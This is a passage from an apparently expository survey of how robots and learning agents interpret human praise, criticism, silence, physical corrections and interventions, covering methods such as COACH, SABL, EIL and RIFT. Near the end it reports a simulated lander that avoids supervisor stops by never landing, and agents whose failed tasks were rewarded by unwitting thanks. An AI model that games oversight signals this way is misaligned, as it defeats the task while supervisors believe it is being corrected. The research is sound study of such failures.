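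On a scale from −50 to +50, people who had been watching a bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8. Those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had been watching a good dog gave it −10.8. So the same step received praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before, which is hard to explain if people were applying a fixed standard.

The results don't match the advantage exactly, though. An alright dog that takes its usual detour does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people clearly criticised it. They may have been partly comparing its route with the best one, or been annoyed that it wasn't improving. The experiment also can't show whether people compared the dog with its usual behaviour or with its recent attempts, because its two earlier walks always matched its reputation.

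MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on the idea that feedback is roughly an advantage, and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning programs consist of an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates from experience whether each action went better or worse than expected. In COACH the teacher replaces the critic. After each reaction, the robot changes the numbers θ that determine its policy by

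Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the teacher's feedback, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The step size α scales each change to θ. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the changes larger for rare actions, to make up for the robot trying them less often.

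If the feedback follows the advantage, this rule leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The rule needs no fixed standard because subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in a situation does not change the average direction of learning. The actions' probabilities must add up to one, so making every action equally more attractive leaves them unchanged.

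The kitchen figures also show why a robot should not try to maximise this kind of feedback. The beginner receives on average 0.1 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 4.4 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 0, and the practised robot also receives 0, because each is compared with itself. The average therefore does not measure how good the robot is, and the only useful information is which actions score above it.

Using COACH, a trainer taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or backing away from it. The trainer sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller, and each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. For one behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

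With TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reactions, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons. It also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still and received a single reward. It then moved forward, because that reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered TAMER's prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action it follows.

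The trial shows that COACH can work on a physical robot with a noisy camera, but the trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what kind of feedback the algorithm needed. This matters because a method can fail when its assumption about the teacher is wrong. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which success depended largely on whether the feedback was of the kind the method assumed. In the kitchen, suppose a teacher praises the draining board five times while the robot is a beginner and criticises it five times later. The policy shaping formula sets d to 0 and returns a probability of 0.50, the same result as if the teacher had given no feedback.

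Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly supported the idea that human teachers judge a learner against a moving standard, but it has also shown that the idea is hard to use. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea beyond human teachers. It argues that any signal measured against a learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

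Teachers can't see a robot's policy. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, point out that teachers infer what a robot has learned from its visible behaviour. In several of the 20 studies they reviewed, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness made it seem to adapt, and people changed how they taught it. Other robots learn only after the session ends.

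Suppose the beginner in the kitchen updates its policy only overnight, but by the afternoon its teacher assumes it has already learned the morning's lesson. The teacher now expects an average of 8.6 when the real average is still 1.6. If the robot puts a mug on the draining board, the teacher's reaction is −2.6, though the true advantage is +4.4. COACH would then make the robot less likely to repeat a clear improvement. A robot could avoid some of these errors by showing whether it has learned a lesson yet.

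It is also hard to tell a change of standard from inconsistency. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who had each watched programs learn three computer games (bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek). Many people gave very different scores to clips that looked nearly identical but came from different times in the session. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward any exploration early on and later expect the program to head for its goal. Tiredness and inattention would also produce different scores, and comparing the clips doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

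Their remedy is to compare scores only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard barely changes in that time. Each window holds ten scored clips, which make 45 pairs, and the program learns which clip in each pair the person preferred. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it treats the pair as a tie. If the scores are advantages, comparing them cancels the teacher's standard, V, as long as V is the same for both. Two actions with values Q1 and Q2 get scores of Q1 − V and Q2 − V, which differ by Q1 − Q2.

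The method worked better than learning from the raw scores in all three games when Ji and Chen used only the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the raw scores in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which models of all 50 people vote on each pair, did best in all three games and beat a reward function written by experts in two of them. Voting makes sense when everyone wants the program to win the same game. It would be much less useful in a kitchen, where people disagree about where mugs belong and the robot needs to know what its own teacher wants.

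### Undo and try again

So far the robot has used criticism only to change how likely it is to repeat an action. But a person who says "no" often wants something done now. Thomaz (2006) explained in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that praise means the last action was good, while criticism can mean both that the action was bad and that the present situation is bad and needs correcting. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) argued in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback is about both the past and what should happen next.

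Thomaz tested one way to act on this in Sophie's kitchen. In the new version, any reward below −0.25 still lowered the value of the last action, and also made Sophie reverse that action if she could. For example, she would put down a spoon she had just picked up, or turn right after turning left. She could not undo using one object on another. Ninety-seven people trained either this version or the original over the web.

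With the undo rule, the average number of failed attempts during training fell from 6.94 to 4.37. The average number of failed attempts before the first successful cake fell from 6.40 to 3.87, and the number of actions needed to reach it fell from about 209 to 165. Sophie also visited fewer different situations. The total number of actions fell by 12 per cent, but this drop could have been due to chance.

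The undo rule suits Sophie's kitchen because most actions there are easy to reverse, but failures are not. The robot doesn't need to know exactly what the teacher meant, since going back a step is often reasonable whether the teacher disliked the action or its result. But the rule can produce the wrong response when the teacher is complaining that the job is unfinished. If the robot puts a mug in the cupboard and leaves the door open, it should respond to "no" by closing the door, but the undo rule would make it take the mug out again.

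For such cases Thomaz programmed a different response on Leonardo, a furry robot that learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. After trying a task, Leonardo leaned forward with its ears up and waited. If the teacher said "good", it raised its confidence in its current idea of the task. If the teacher said "no", it waited for them to lead it through the remaining steps and stored the completed attempt as a new example. The reasoning is that someone who answers "no" to "was that right?" has usually also agreed to help. Thomaz concluded that a robot will probably need to wait for guidance when a teacher is ready to give it, and to undo its action and try again when exploring alone.

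### When criticism tells less than praise, and when it tells more

The policy shaping formula gives praise and criticism equal weight. This is correct if each action is good or bad regardless of the others, but not if only one of many possible actions is right.

Suppose the kitchen has ten places for a mug and the teacher wants one of them. If the teacher is never wrong, one "good" ends the search, but the first "no" still leaves nine places to try. A robot that tries them in random order will hear "no" an average of 4.5 times before it hears "good".

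Griffith and colleagues give a second formula for this case. The probability that action a is the right one is proportional to C^(d of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d for all the other actions). With ten possible places for the mug and C at 0.7, each place starts at 0.10. One praise doubles the probability for that place, to about 0.21. One criticism lowers it to about 0.05, but each of the other nine places rises only from 0.100 to 0.106, so the robot learns almost nothing about where to put the mug.

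With only two places, praise and criticism are equally informative, because "not the shelf" means "the cupboard". If most places are acceptable, criticism is more informative. Suppose the teacher objects to only one of the ten places, the shelf above the cooker. Praise for one of the others still leaves nine places that might be forbidden, while a reliable "no" identifies the forbidden one at once. Many household rules are like this. For example, there are usually many acceptable ways to carry a knife and a few dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues note that when a supervisor blocks a catastrophic action, the robot can treat the block as strong negative feedback. It doesn't need to know which alternative is best to avoid that action in future.

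Criticism is also more informative when it comes from someone who rarely gives it. Suppose a teacher praises 95 per cent of good actions and 60 per cent of bad ones, and criticises the rest. Praise from this teacher raises the probability that an action is good only from 0.50 to 0.61, whereas criticism lowers it to 0.11. The players in Sophie's kitchen gave far more praise than criticism, and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) notes that this common tendency can keep a robot from learning the best behaviour. The study examines whether people are even more lenient with a robot they find cute. If they are, a cute robot should give more weight to rare criticism than a plain one should.

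The balance between praise and criticism shifts again as the robot improves. In the kitchen example, the beginner could receive +8.4 for using the cupboard and −1.6 for using the sink, so its strongest signals were praise. The practised robot receives +1.4 for the cupboard and −8.6 for the sink. If the teacher compares each action with the robot's usual behaviour, most of the strong reactions it still gets will be about its mistakes.

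## What does silence mean?

A teacher gives a robot less feedback as it improves, and even at the start many of its actions get no reaction. Suppose the robot puts a mug on the shelf and its teacher, who is free to say "good" or "no", says neither. A designer can make the robot ignore the silence, count it as a score of zero, or estimate how likely this particular teacher would be to stay silent if the shelf were the right place and if it were the wrong one.

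### Ignoring silence or scoring it as zero

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compared these options using two simple learners. Both count praise as +1 and criticism as −1, and choose the action with the highest average score in the current situation. One leaves silent attempts out of the average, much as TAMER does, while the other includes them as zeros.

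The zeros can wear away what a robot has learned. Suppose a teacher has praised the cupboard four times, for an average of +1, and has praised the draining board three times and criticised it once, for an average of +0.5. The teacher then decides that the robot knows the job and stops commenting. After five silent trips to the cupboard, its average is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the robot goes back to the draining board. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point out that giving silence a positive score wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If the score is lower than the score for praise, each silence still pulls down the average of a praised action. (COACH avoids the problem, because feedback of zero leaves its policy unchanged.)

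A robot that ignores silence keeps what it has learned, but it can miss a lot of information. Some teachers praise good actions and say nothing about bad ones. If such a teacher silently watches the robot put ten mugs on the shelf, the shelf still has a score of zero, the same as a place the robot has never tried, so the robot has no reason to try somewhere new first. Scoring silence as zero gives the same result here.

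### Reading silence through a teaching strategy

Loftin and colleagues' own method, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), models how the teacher decides whether to speak. The teacher first judges whether the action was the one they wanted, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If they think the action was right, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise criticise it. The two silence probabilities describe the teaching strategy. There are two ways for a right action to meet with silence: the teacher recognises it and says nothing, or mistakes it for a wrong one and says nothing. Adding them up, and doing the same for a wrong action, gives

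P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

A robot can put a mug in one of two places, each equally likely to be right, and its teacher misjudges 10 per cent of actions. If the teacher only praises, μ+ is 0 and μ− is 1. The teacher then stays silent after 10 per cent of right actions, because they are misjudged, and after 90 per cent of wrong ones. After a silence, the chance that the action was right is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. The table gives the result for other strategies.

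| Teacher | μ+ | μ− | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Chance the action was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only praises | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 18% |
| Equally likely to stay silent either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Only criticises | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |

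In the middle row, silence carries no information, so the robot is right to ignore it. In the top and bottom rows, it is as informative as an explicit "no" or "good".

The teacher's strategy changes only the meaning of silence. SABL treats explicit praise and criticism from all of these teachers the way the policy shaping formula does when C is 0.9. Because SABL uses a single error rate for both kinds of mistake, it can't give extra weight to a lenient teacher's rare criticism.

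The number of options matters, as it does with explicit praise and criticism. If there are four places for a mug, one silence from the teacher who only criticises raises the probability that the robot chose the right place from 25 to 75 per cent. One silence from the teacher who only praises lowers it to about 4 per cent, but leaves the other three places tied at 32 per cent each.

### Which strategies people use

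Loftin and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. People could use the keyboard to reward or punish the dog, or they could do nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

The researchers classified each session by whether the person responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and more than half of its incorrect ones. In 93 sessions, people responded to most moves of both kinds, which Loftin and colleagues call a balanced strategy. In 125 sessions, people used a reward-focused strategy, rewarding most correct moves and not responding to most incorrect ones. Only 6 sessions were punishment-focused, the reverse pattern. In 3 sessions, people were inactive, responding to fewer than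 half the moves of either kind. By this count, silence meant "wrong" more often than not in over half the sessions.

These proportions wouldn't hold everywhere. The 2014 paper gives the figures as numbers of participants, but the fuller 2015 account shows that they count training sessions, and one person could train several dogs. The researchers also recruited some participants from online groups for dog trainers, who commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad. In three later studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. These workers received 25 cents, and another 25 if their learner reached 90 per cent accuracy, so they had a reason to comment on everything. A person at home is usually doing something else while the robot works, and will probably comment on a smaller share of its actions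 than the paid workers did.

Loftin and colleagues also tried replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow, but this made no clear difference to people's training strategies. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24 per cent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14 per cent without the sound, though this difference could be due to chance.

Error rates in the explicit feedback were low, at 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent for the first group of paid workers. One volunteer attributed their errors to hitting the wrong buttons.

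### Does reading silence help?

The first user study compared SABL with the two averaging learners. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for the learner that ignored silence and 19 per cent for the one that counted it as zero.

Reading silence can't explain this large difference. Loftin and colleagues set both of SABL's silence probabilities to 0.1, which makes silence uninformative, so SABL was ignoring it too. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. SABL treats praise and criticism as evidence about which move is right, and it uses only the last signal after each move, so a person who presses the wrong key can correct the mistake at once. The averaging learners instead added up every signal.

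The test of silence came in the second study, with a version called Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, which estimates the teacher's strategy during training. It gives each action in each situation a score:

score = α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

The value of α depends on the error rate, and β depends on the strategy. If silence seems to follow wrong actions more often than right ones, β is negative and each silence counts against the action. For the teacher in the table who mostly praises, one silence counts about 70 per cent as much as a criticism. To find β, the program starts with a guessed policy, calculates the silence probabilities that would best fit the record if that policy were right, and uses them to rescore every action. This produces a new guess, and the program repeats the process until the guess stops changing.

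The robot can use what it knows about mugs to interpret silence about plates. Suppose it is already sure that mugs go in the cupboard, and gives equal probability to a teacher who comments on nearly everything (both silence probabilities at 0.1), one who mostly praises and one who mostly criticises. The teacher praises a mug in the cupboard and says nothing about a mug on the shelf. With a 10 per cent error rate, the probability that this teacher mostly praises rises from 33 to 87 per cent. If the robot then puts a plate in one of two possible racks and hears nothing, the chance that it chose the right rack falls from 50 to about 20 per cent. All this depends on the teacher saying something at some point. If they never do, the record fits "silence means right" as well as it fits "silence means wrong". (The problem of learning a task and a teacher's habits together is more general than this,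 and arises for every kind of signal.)

In the second study, 26 of 43 people finished training at least one dog, and most of them had experience with real dogs. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. Both took about as long to get half and then three-quarters of the moves right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This is consistent with I-SABL needing some explicit feedback before it could infer what silence meant.

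About four in ten people in each study never finished a session, and Loftin and colleagues analysed only finished sessions. If people left because their dog was learning badly, the completion rates look better than they should. The second study also left out the averaging learners, so it shows only that, among people who mostly reward, estimating the strategy works better than assuming silence is uninformative.

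Simulated teachers also made it possible to test the wrong assumptions. The learner moved around a grid and had to work out which of 192 tasks the teacher was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps the learner needed.

| What the learner assumed | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
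| Reward-focused | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 66 | usually failed | 51 |

When simulated teachers used silence to mean approval or rejection, ignoring it more than doubled the robot's learning time, but the robot still learned. Assuming the opposite strategy usually prevented learning, because the robot took silent rejection as approval or silent approval as rejection. Ignoring silence is therefore the safest choice if a designer has to use one fixed rule for everyone. I-SABL got most of the benefit of knowing a teacher's strategy without being told it. However, the simulated teachers followed SABL's equations exactly, which real people will not do.

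### When "silence means good" works for another reason

In their 2015 study of policy shaping with human teachers, Cederborg and colleagues also tested what silence means. They had 26 people judge the same recorded games of a version of Pac-Man, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The game paused after every action to let them respond, but on average they were still silent about 30 per cent of the time.

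For the first two scored videos, the instructions didn't mention silence. The researchers then told half the group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. People then judged the same two games again, mirrored left to right so they looked new. A learning program played 1,000 games with the help of each person's feedback, and the table shows its average score on the two boards.

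| Feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Human feedback was more useful than the simulated teacher's, apparently because the simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and criticised every other. Telling people that silence meant "good" removed most of this advantage. This may be because the instruction was to press the "correct" key only when sure that an action was the best one, so reasonable moves no longer got explicit approval. Telling people that silence meant "bad" made little difference.

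Cederborg and colleagues then kept the same feedback and changed only how the program interpreted silence. Reading silence as "good" improved its performance. This worked better than reading silence as "bad", even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

Treating silence as "good" can help a program that hasn't yet explored the board even if the silences mean nothing, so the result doesn't show that people mean "good" by silence whatever they are told. The researchers had recorded the games themselves, and the actions in them were much better than random ones. Pac-Man won some of these games, whereas a player moving at random almost always dies. Any rule that favours the recorded actions therefore helps the program by making it copy a fairly good player. As a check, the researchers gave the program a false record that marked every action in the videos as good,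 and another that marked every action as bad. The program did significantly better with the all-good record.

The same confusion arises once a household robot is competent. Suppose 80 per cent of its choices are right. If its teacher's silence carries no information, an action met with silence is still 80 per cent likely to be right, and treating silence as approval will seem to work. If the teacher mostly praises, with the probabilities in the SABL table, silence lowers the chance to 47 per cent. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to compare how often the actions met with silence are right with its usual rate of success. Cederborg and colleagues thought that the meaning of silence might differ between teachers, and that settling the question would take tasks with different proportions of good and bad actions.

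### Praise that stops when the lesson is over

SABL assumes that a teacher's strategy stays the same throughout training. An early sign that this might be wrong came from Cobot, a program that ran in LambdaMOO, an online community where people chatted and acted out scenes in text. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described it in *Cobot* (2001). Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people or starting a word game called a roll call. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spank as mild criticism. It learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of the people in the room.

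Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Cobot seems to have learned what its most active teacher wanted, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which in reinforcement learning usually means that performance is getting worse. This user responded to 594 actions and strongly preferred roll calls. Cobot came to choose a roll call 99 per cent of the time on this user's behalf, and its behaviour shifted towards roll calls whenever the user was in the room. The user still gave less feedback as time went on.

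Users in LambdaMOO came to give less reward and less punishment, so the drop in average reward wasn't just users switching from praise to punishment. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users stop bothering to reward correct behaviour or punish an occasional mistake. Boredom could also explain the decline, and they acknowledge that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and could tire of a feature they had liked. The decline doesn't show whether a user who went quiet was content or had lost interest.

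Some of the dog trainers also changed strategy. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of 85 per cent of sessions, and in 7 per cent they moved from only rewarding to a balanced strategy. One person described ignoring the dog's mistakes throughout but, once the dog had improved, rewarding correct moves only at random. This person's silence was at first a sign of a mistake, but it became a much weaker sign later because it could also follow a correct move.

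A robot that misses such a change can unlearn the right answer. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that mugs go in the cupboard rather than on the shelf, and has correctly worked out that its teacher mostly praises. The teacher then stops praising because the matter seems settled. If the robot still interprets silence as before, three silent trips to the cupboard lower its confidence to 51 per cent, and a fourth lowers it to 19 per cent. SABL then has the same fault as the learner that scores silence as zero, but unlearns faster. I-SABL would be slow to correct this, because it fits one strategy to the whole record. Loftin and colleagues suggested extending the model to let the strategy change. A simple version could give more weight to recent feedback, or lower the predicted chance of praise for an action the teacher has already praised many times.

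### Silence from someone who isn't watching

All these interpretations assume that the teacher saw what happened. At home, the teacher may be reading or in another room, or the robot's body may block their view of the shelf. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* notes that watching a learner takes mental effort, so people can't be expected to do it constantly. As a teacher tires, they may let more good and bad actions pass without comment, which makes their silence less informative.

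The SABL equations can include an absent teacher. Let w be the probability that the teacher was watching. An absent teacher is always silent, so

P(silence | right) = (1 − w) + w × [(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−]

and the equation for a wrong action changes in the same way. For a teacher who only praises and misjudges 10 per cent of actions, silence leaves an action 10 per cent likely to be right if they were certainly watching. The figure is 17 per cent if w is 0.9, 37 per cent if w is 0.5, and 50 per cent if they were certainly away.

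Accounting for the teacher's attention adds nothing to SABL if the robot can't tell when the teacher is watching. A teacher who praises every action they think is right, but watches only half the time, produces the same record as one who always watches and praises half of those actions. The robot would treat every silence as the 37 per cent kind. A camera that tracks where the teacher is looking would let the robot tell whether a silent teacher was watching. It could then count silence strongly against the shelf when the teacher was looking at it, and ignore silence from a teacher in the next room.

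The calculation also requires the teacher's absence to be unrelated to how well the robot is doing. Current models differ on this. B-Pref, a set of simulated teachers from 2021, includes one that may skip a comparison when both clips show poor behaviour, so a skipped comparison suggests that the robot did badly in both. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts these teachers to good-or-bad ratings of single clips and removes ratings at random. Random removal suits a teacher who is interrupted by a phone call, but not one who leaves the kitchen because the robot is finally doing well or because it is doing too badly to watch.

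*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) used the teacher's attention to decide what a robot should try. The robot learned to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table. When the teacher was watching, it divided its attempts between actions the teacher had already approved and actions the teacher hadn't yet seen. When the teacher wasn't watching, it kept to approved actions if it knew any, which made it less likely to push the cup off the table.

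In simulation, the attentive teacher commented on 90 per cent of actions and the inattentive one on none. When the teacher was attentive in only 20 of 100 rounds, this method collected 44 per cent more reward over all of training than ordinary policy shaping. When the teacher was always attentive, the gain was only 6 per cent. Ten people then supervised a real robot for 14 rounds and sat behind a curtain for six, but the difference in that test was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers told the robot when each person was watching, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work if the robot had to judge this from a camera.

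Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, observed that earlier learning methods treated missing feedback the same way whether the teacher was absent or was watching and chose not to comment. Their robot asked for attention when it had no record of an approved action in its current situation, then left the person alone for a set number of actions. Twelve people divided their time between teaching a robot to sort cups and copying out words by hand. They copied 77.5 per cent more and gave 48.5 per cent less feedback than with the 2018 method, and the robot performed no worse. Each test covered only 12 of the robot's actions, so the study offers little evidence of how people would respond to such requests after a month.

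Asking also makes silence easier to interpret. If the teacher turns round, looks at the mug and still says nothing, the robot can rule out that they missed it. People may also comment differently when asked. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment that compares good-or-bad ratings requested by the system with ratings people volunteer.

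A person can look in the right direction and still not see the result if it is hidden. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small language models that did online tasks for simulated users and retrained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. A separate model classified each user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. Silence, "hmm" and leaving without a word all counted as unclear, and the system did not learn from them.

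On a shopping task where users knew whether they had got the right item, the most cautious version of this reader kept four of five learners close to the best achievable level for two weeks. These learners then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons, although the lessons were still mostly correct. Ignoring unclear reactions protects a learner from false approval but can leave it with little to learn from.

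On a customer service task, the customers saw only the conversation and couldn't check whether the agent had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers were simulated and the agent had no body, but a teacher in a kitchen can just as easily thank a robot for putting away a mug they can't see. Asking for feedback more often wouldn't help unless the robot first moved out of the way so the teacher could see the shelf.

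## What do corrections and interventions reveal?

A teacher who dislikes where the robot is taking a mug can also grab the arm and move it. This gives the robot more information than a "no". The path the teacher guides the arm along shows a motion they like better, and the moment they took hold suggests that the robot had just gone beyond what they would tolerate. If they touched the arm on only one of twenty trips, the other nineteen were probably acceptable, unless they missed a mistake. A supervisor who can only step in can show approval only by doing nothing, unlike a teacher who could have said "good".

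### Learning from a push

Many robots that work near people give way when someone pushes them and return to their planned path when the person lets go, because their software treats the push as a disturbance. If such a robot carries coffee too high above the table, the person has to hold its arm down and do it again next time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong reward function.

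They assume that the person judges a path by adding up a few features, each with its own weight. For a robot carrying coffee, the features might be how low it holds the mug and how upright it keeps it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot knows the features but not the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out how its planned path would look if it bent in the direction of the push, and compares the two:

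new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The step size α sets how much one push changes the robot's weights. The robot then replans the rest of the job with the new weights. Suppose α is 1 and the teacher pushes the arm down.

| | How low | How upright |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Corrected path | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Difference | +0.5 | −0.3 |
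| Old weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weight | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The robot has correctly learned to carry the mug lower, but it has also wrongly learned that keeping the mug upright matters less. The teacher tilted the mug only because it is hard to push down an arm with several joints without twisting it. After a second such push, the weight for uprightness would be −0.1, and the robot would prefer to tilt the mug. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They address it by updating only the weight of the feature that best matches the correction. In the example, the robot would change the weight for height and leave the weight for uprightness at 0.5.

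In user studies, people corrected a real robot arm that had started a task with the wrong weights. They taught it to do the rest of the task properly and preferred it to a robot that didn't learn. Learning weights lets the robot apply a correction elsewhere. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also move closer to the next.

The method assumes that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person cares about. Suppose the teacher pushes the arm sideways to keep it away from a wine glass, but the robot has no feature for distance from the glass. The push also lowers the mug slightly, which raises the robot's height feature by 0.1 because that feature increases as the mug gets lower. The robot therefore increases the feature's weight from 0.5 to 0.6. It will then carry mugs lower, which may bring them closer to the glass. Updating one feature at a time doesn't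 prevent this mistake, because the relevant feature isn't on the list.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this either. A robot can assign a probability to every possible set of weights and still never ask whether any of them is right. The proposed remedy, situational confidence, is to measure how well the robot can explain the push at all, and to learn less from pushes it can't explain. No combination of weights for height and uprightness gives a person a reason to push the arm sideways, so the robot should hardly change its weights. This keeps it from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't know about the glass, and the teacher will have to push it away again next time. (A teacher who can talk might supply the missing reason by saying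 "mind the glass".)

### The boundary of "good enough"

Supervisors of many robots and vehicles take over the controls instead of pushing the machine, then hand them back. The simplest way for a robot to learn from this is to copy what the person did while in control. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot trained this way learns how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. If an expert driver takes over whenever a car skids towards the edge of a track, the car can learn how to steer back. It should also learn from the rest of the drive, when the expert did not intervene, that it is better to stay in the middle of the track.

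Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the person has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind. They leave the robot alone while it stays within this range, even if they would have done something different, and take over as soon as it leaves. The program learns a cost for every action in every situation, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest cost. The person's behaviour sets three requirements:

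- If the robot acted and the person did nothing, the cost of the action should be no higher than a threshold, B.
- If the robot acted shortly before a takeover, the cost should be above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

When an estimated cost breaks one of the first two rules, the program incurs a penalty equal to the size of the error. With B set to 0, as Spencer and colleagues did, an estimate of −0.2 for an action that the person allowed incurs no penalty. An estimate of −0.4 for an action just before a takeover incurs a penalty of 0.4, and the program raises the estimate. In tests on a real and a simulated driving task, EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

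Spencer and colleagues' method needs so little human effort because it aims only for behaviour that is good enough. To learn the best action in every situation, the robot would need the expert's input in all of them. But learning only which behaviour is unacceptable may not show the robot what it is supposed to achieve.

### A lander that never lands

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how a robot can stay within the boundary and still fail. It uses Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a program has to land a spacecraft. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too quickly near the ground. A program trained with RLIF, a 2024 method that counts each stop as −1 and tries to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground altogether. In the kitchen, if a teacher stops the arm only when it is about to drop a mug,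 the robot can avoid being stopped just as well by leaving every mug in the sink as by handling them carefully.

The geometry in the title describes how much the stops rule out. Pronovost and colleagues represent each policy by how often it leads the robot to take each action in each situation. The possible combinations form a many-sided shape called a polytope, and the policies with the fewest stops make up one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, the face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding stops is the same as doing the task well. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, the face is large and includes many useless policies. The researchers measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face.

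Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), begins with a prior policy that already does part of the task, such as one trained by copying demonstrations. At each step, it gives the robot a score of

−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

and the robot tries to maximise the discounted total. Here φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops action a in situation s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities of the new policy, π, have moved from those of the prior policy, π₀. The weight ω is small (0.001 in the lander tests), so avoiding stops comes first and the prior policy mainly decides between the options that remain.

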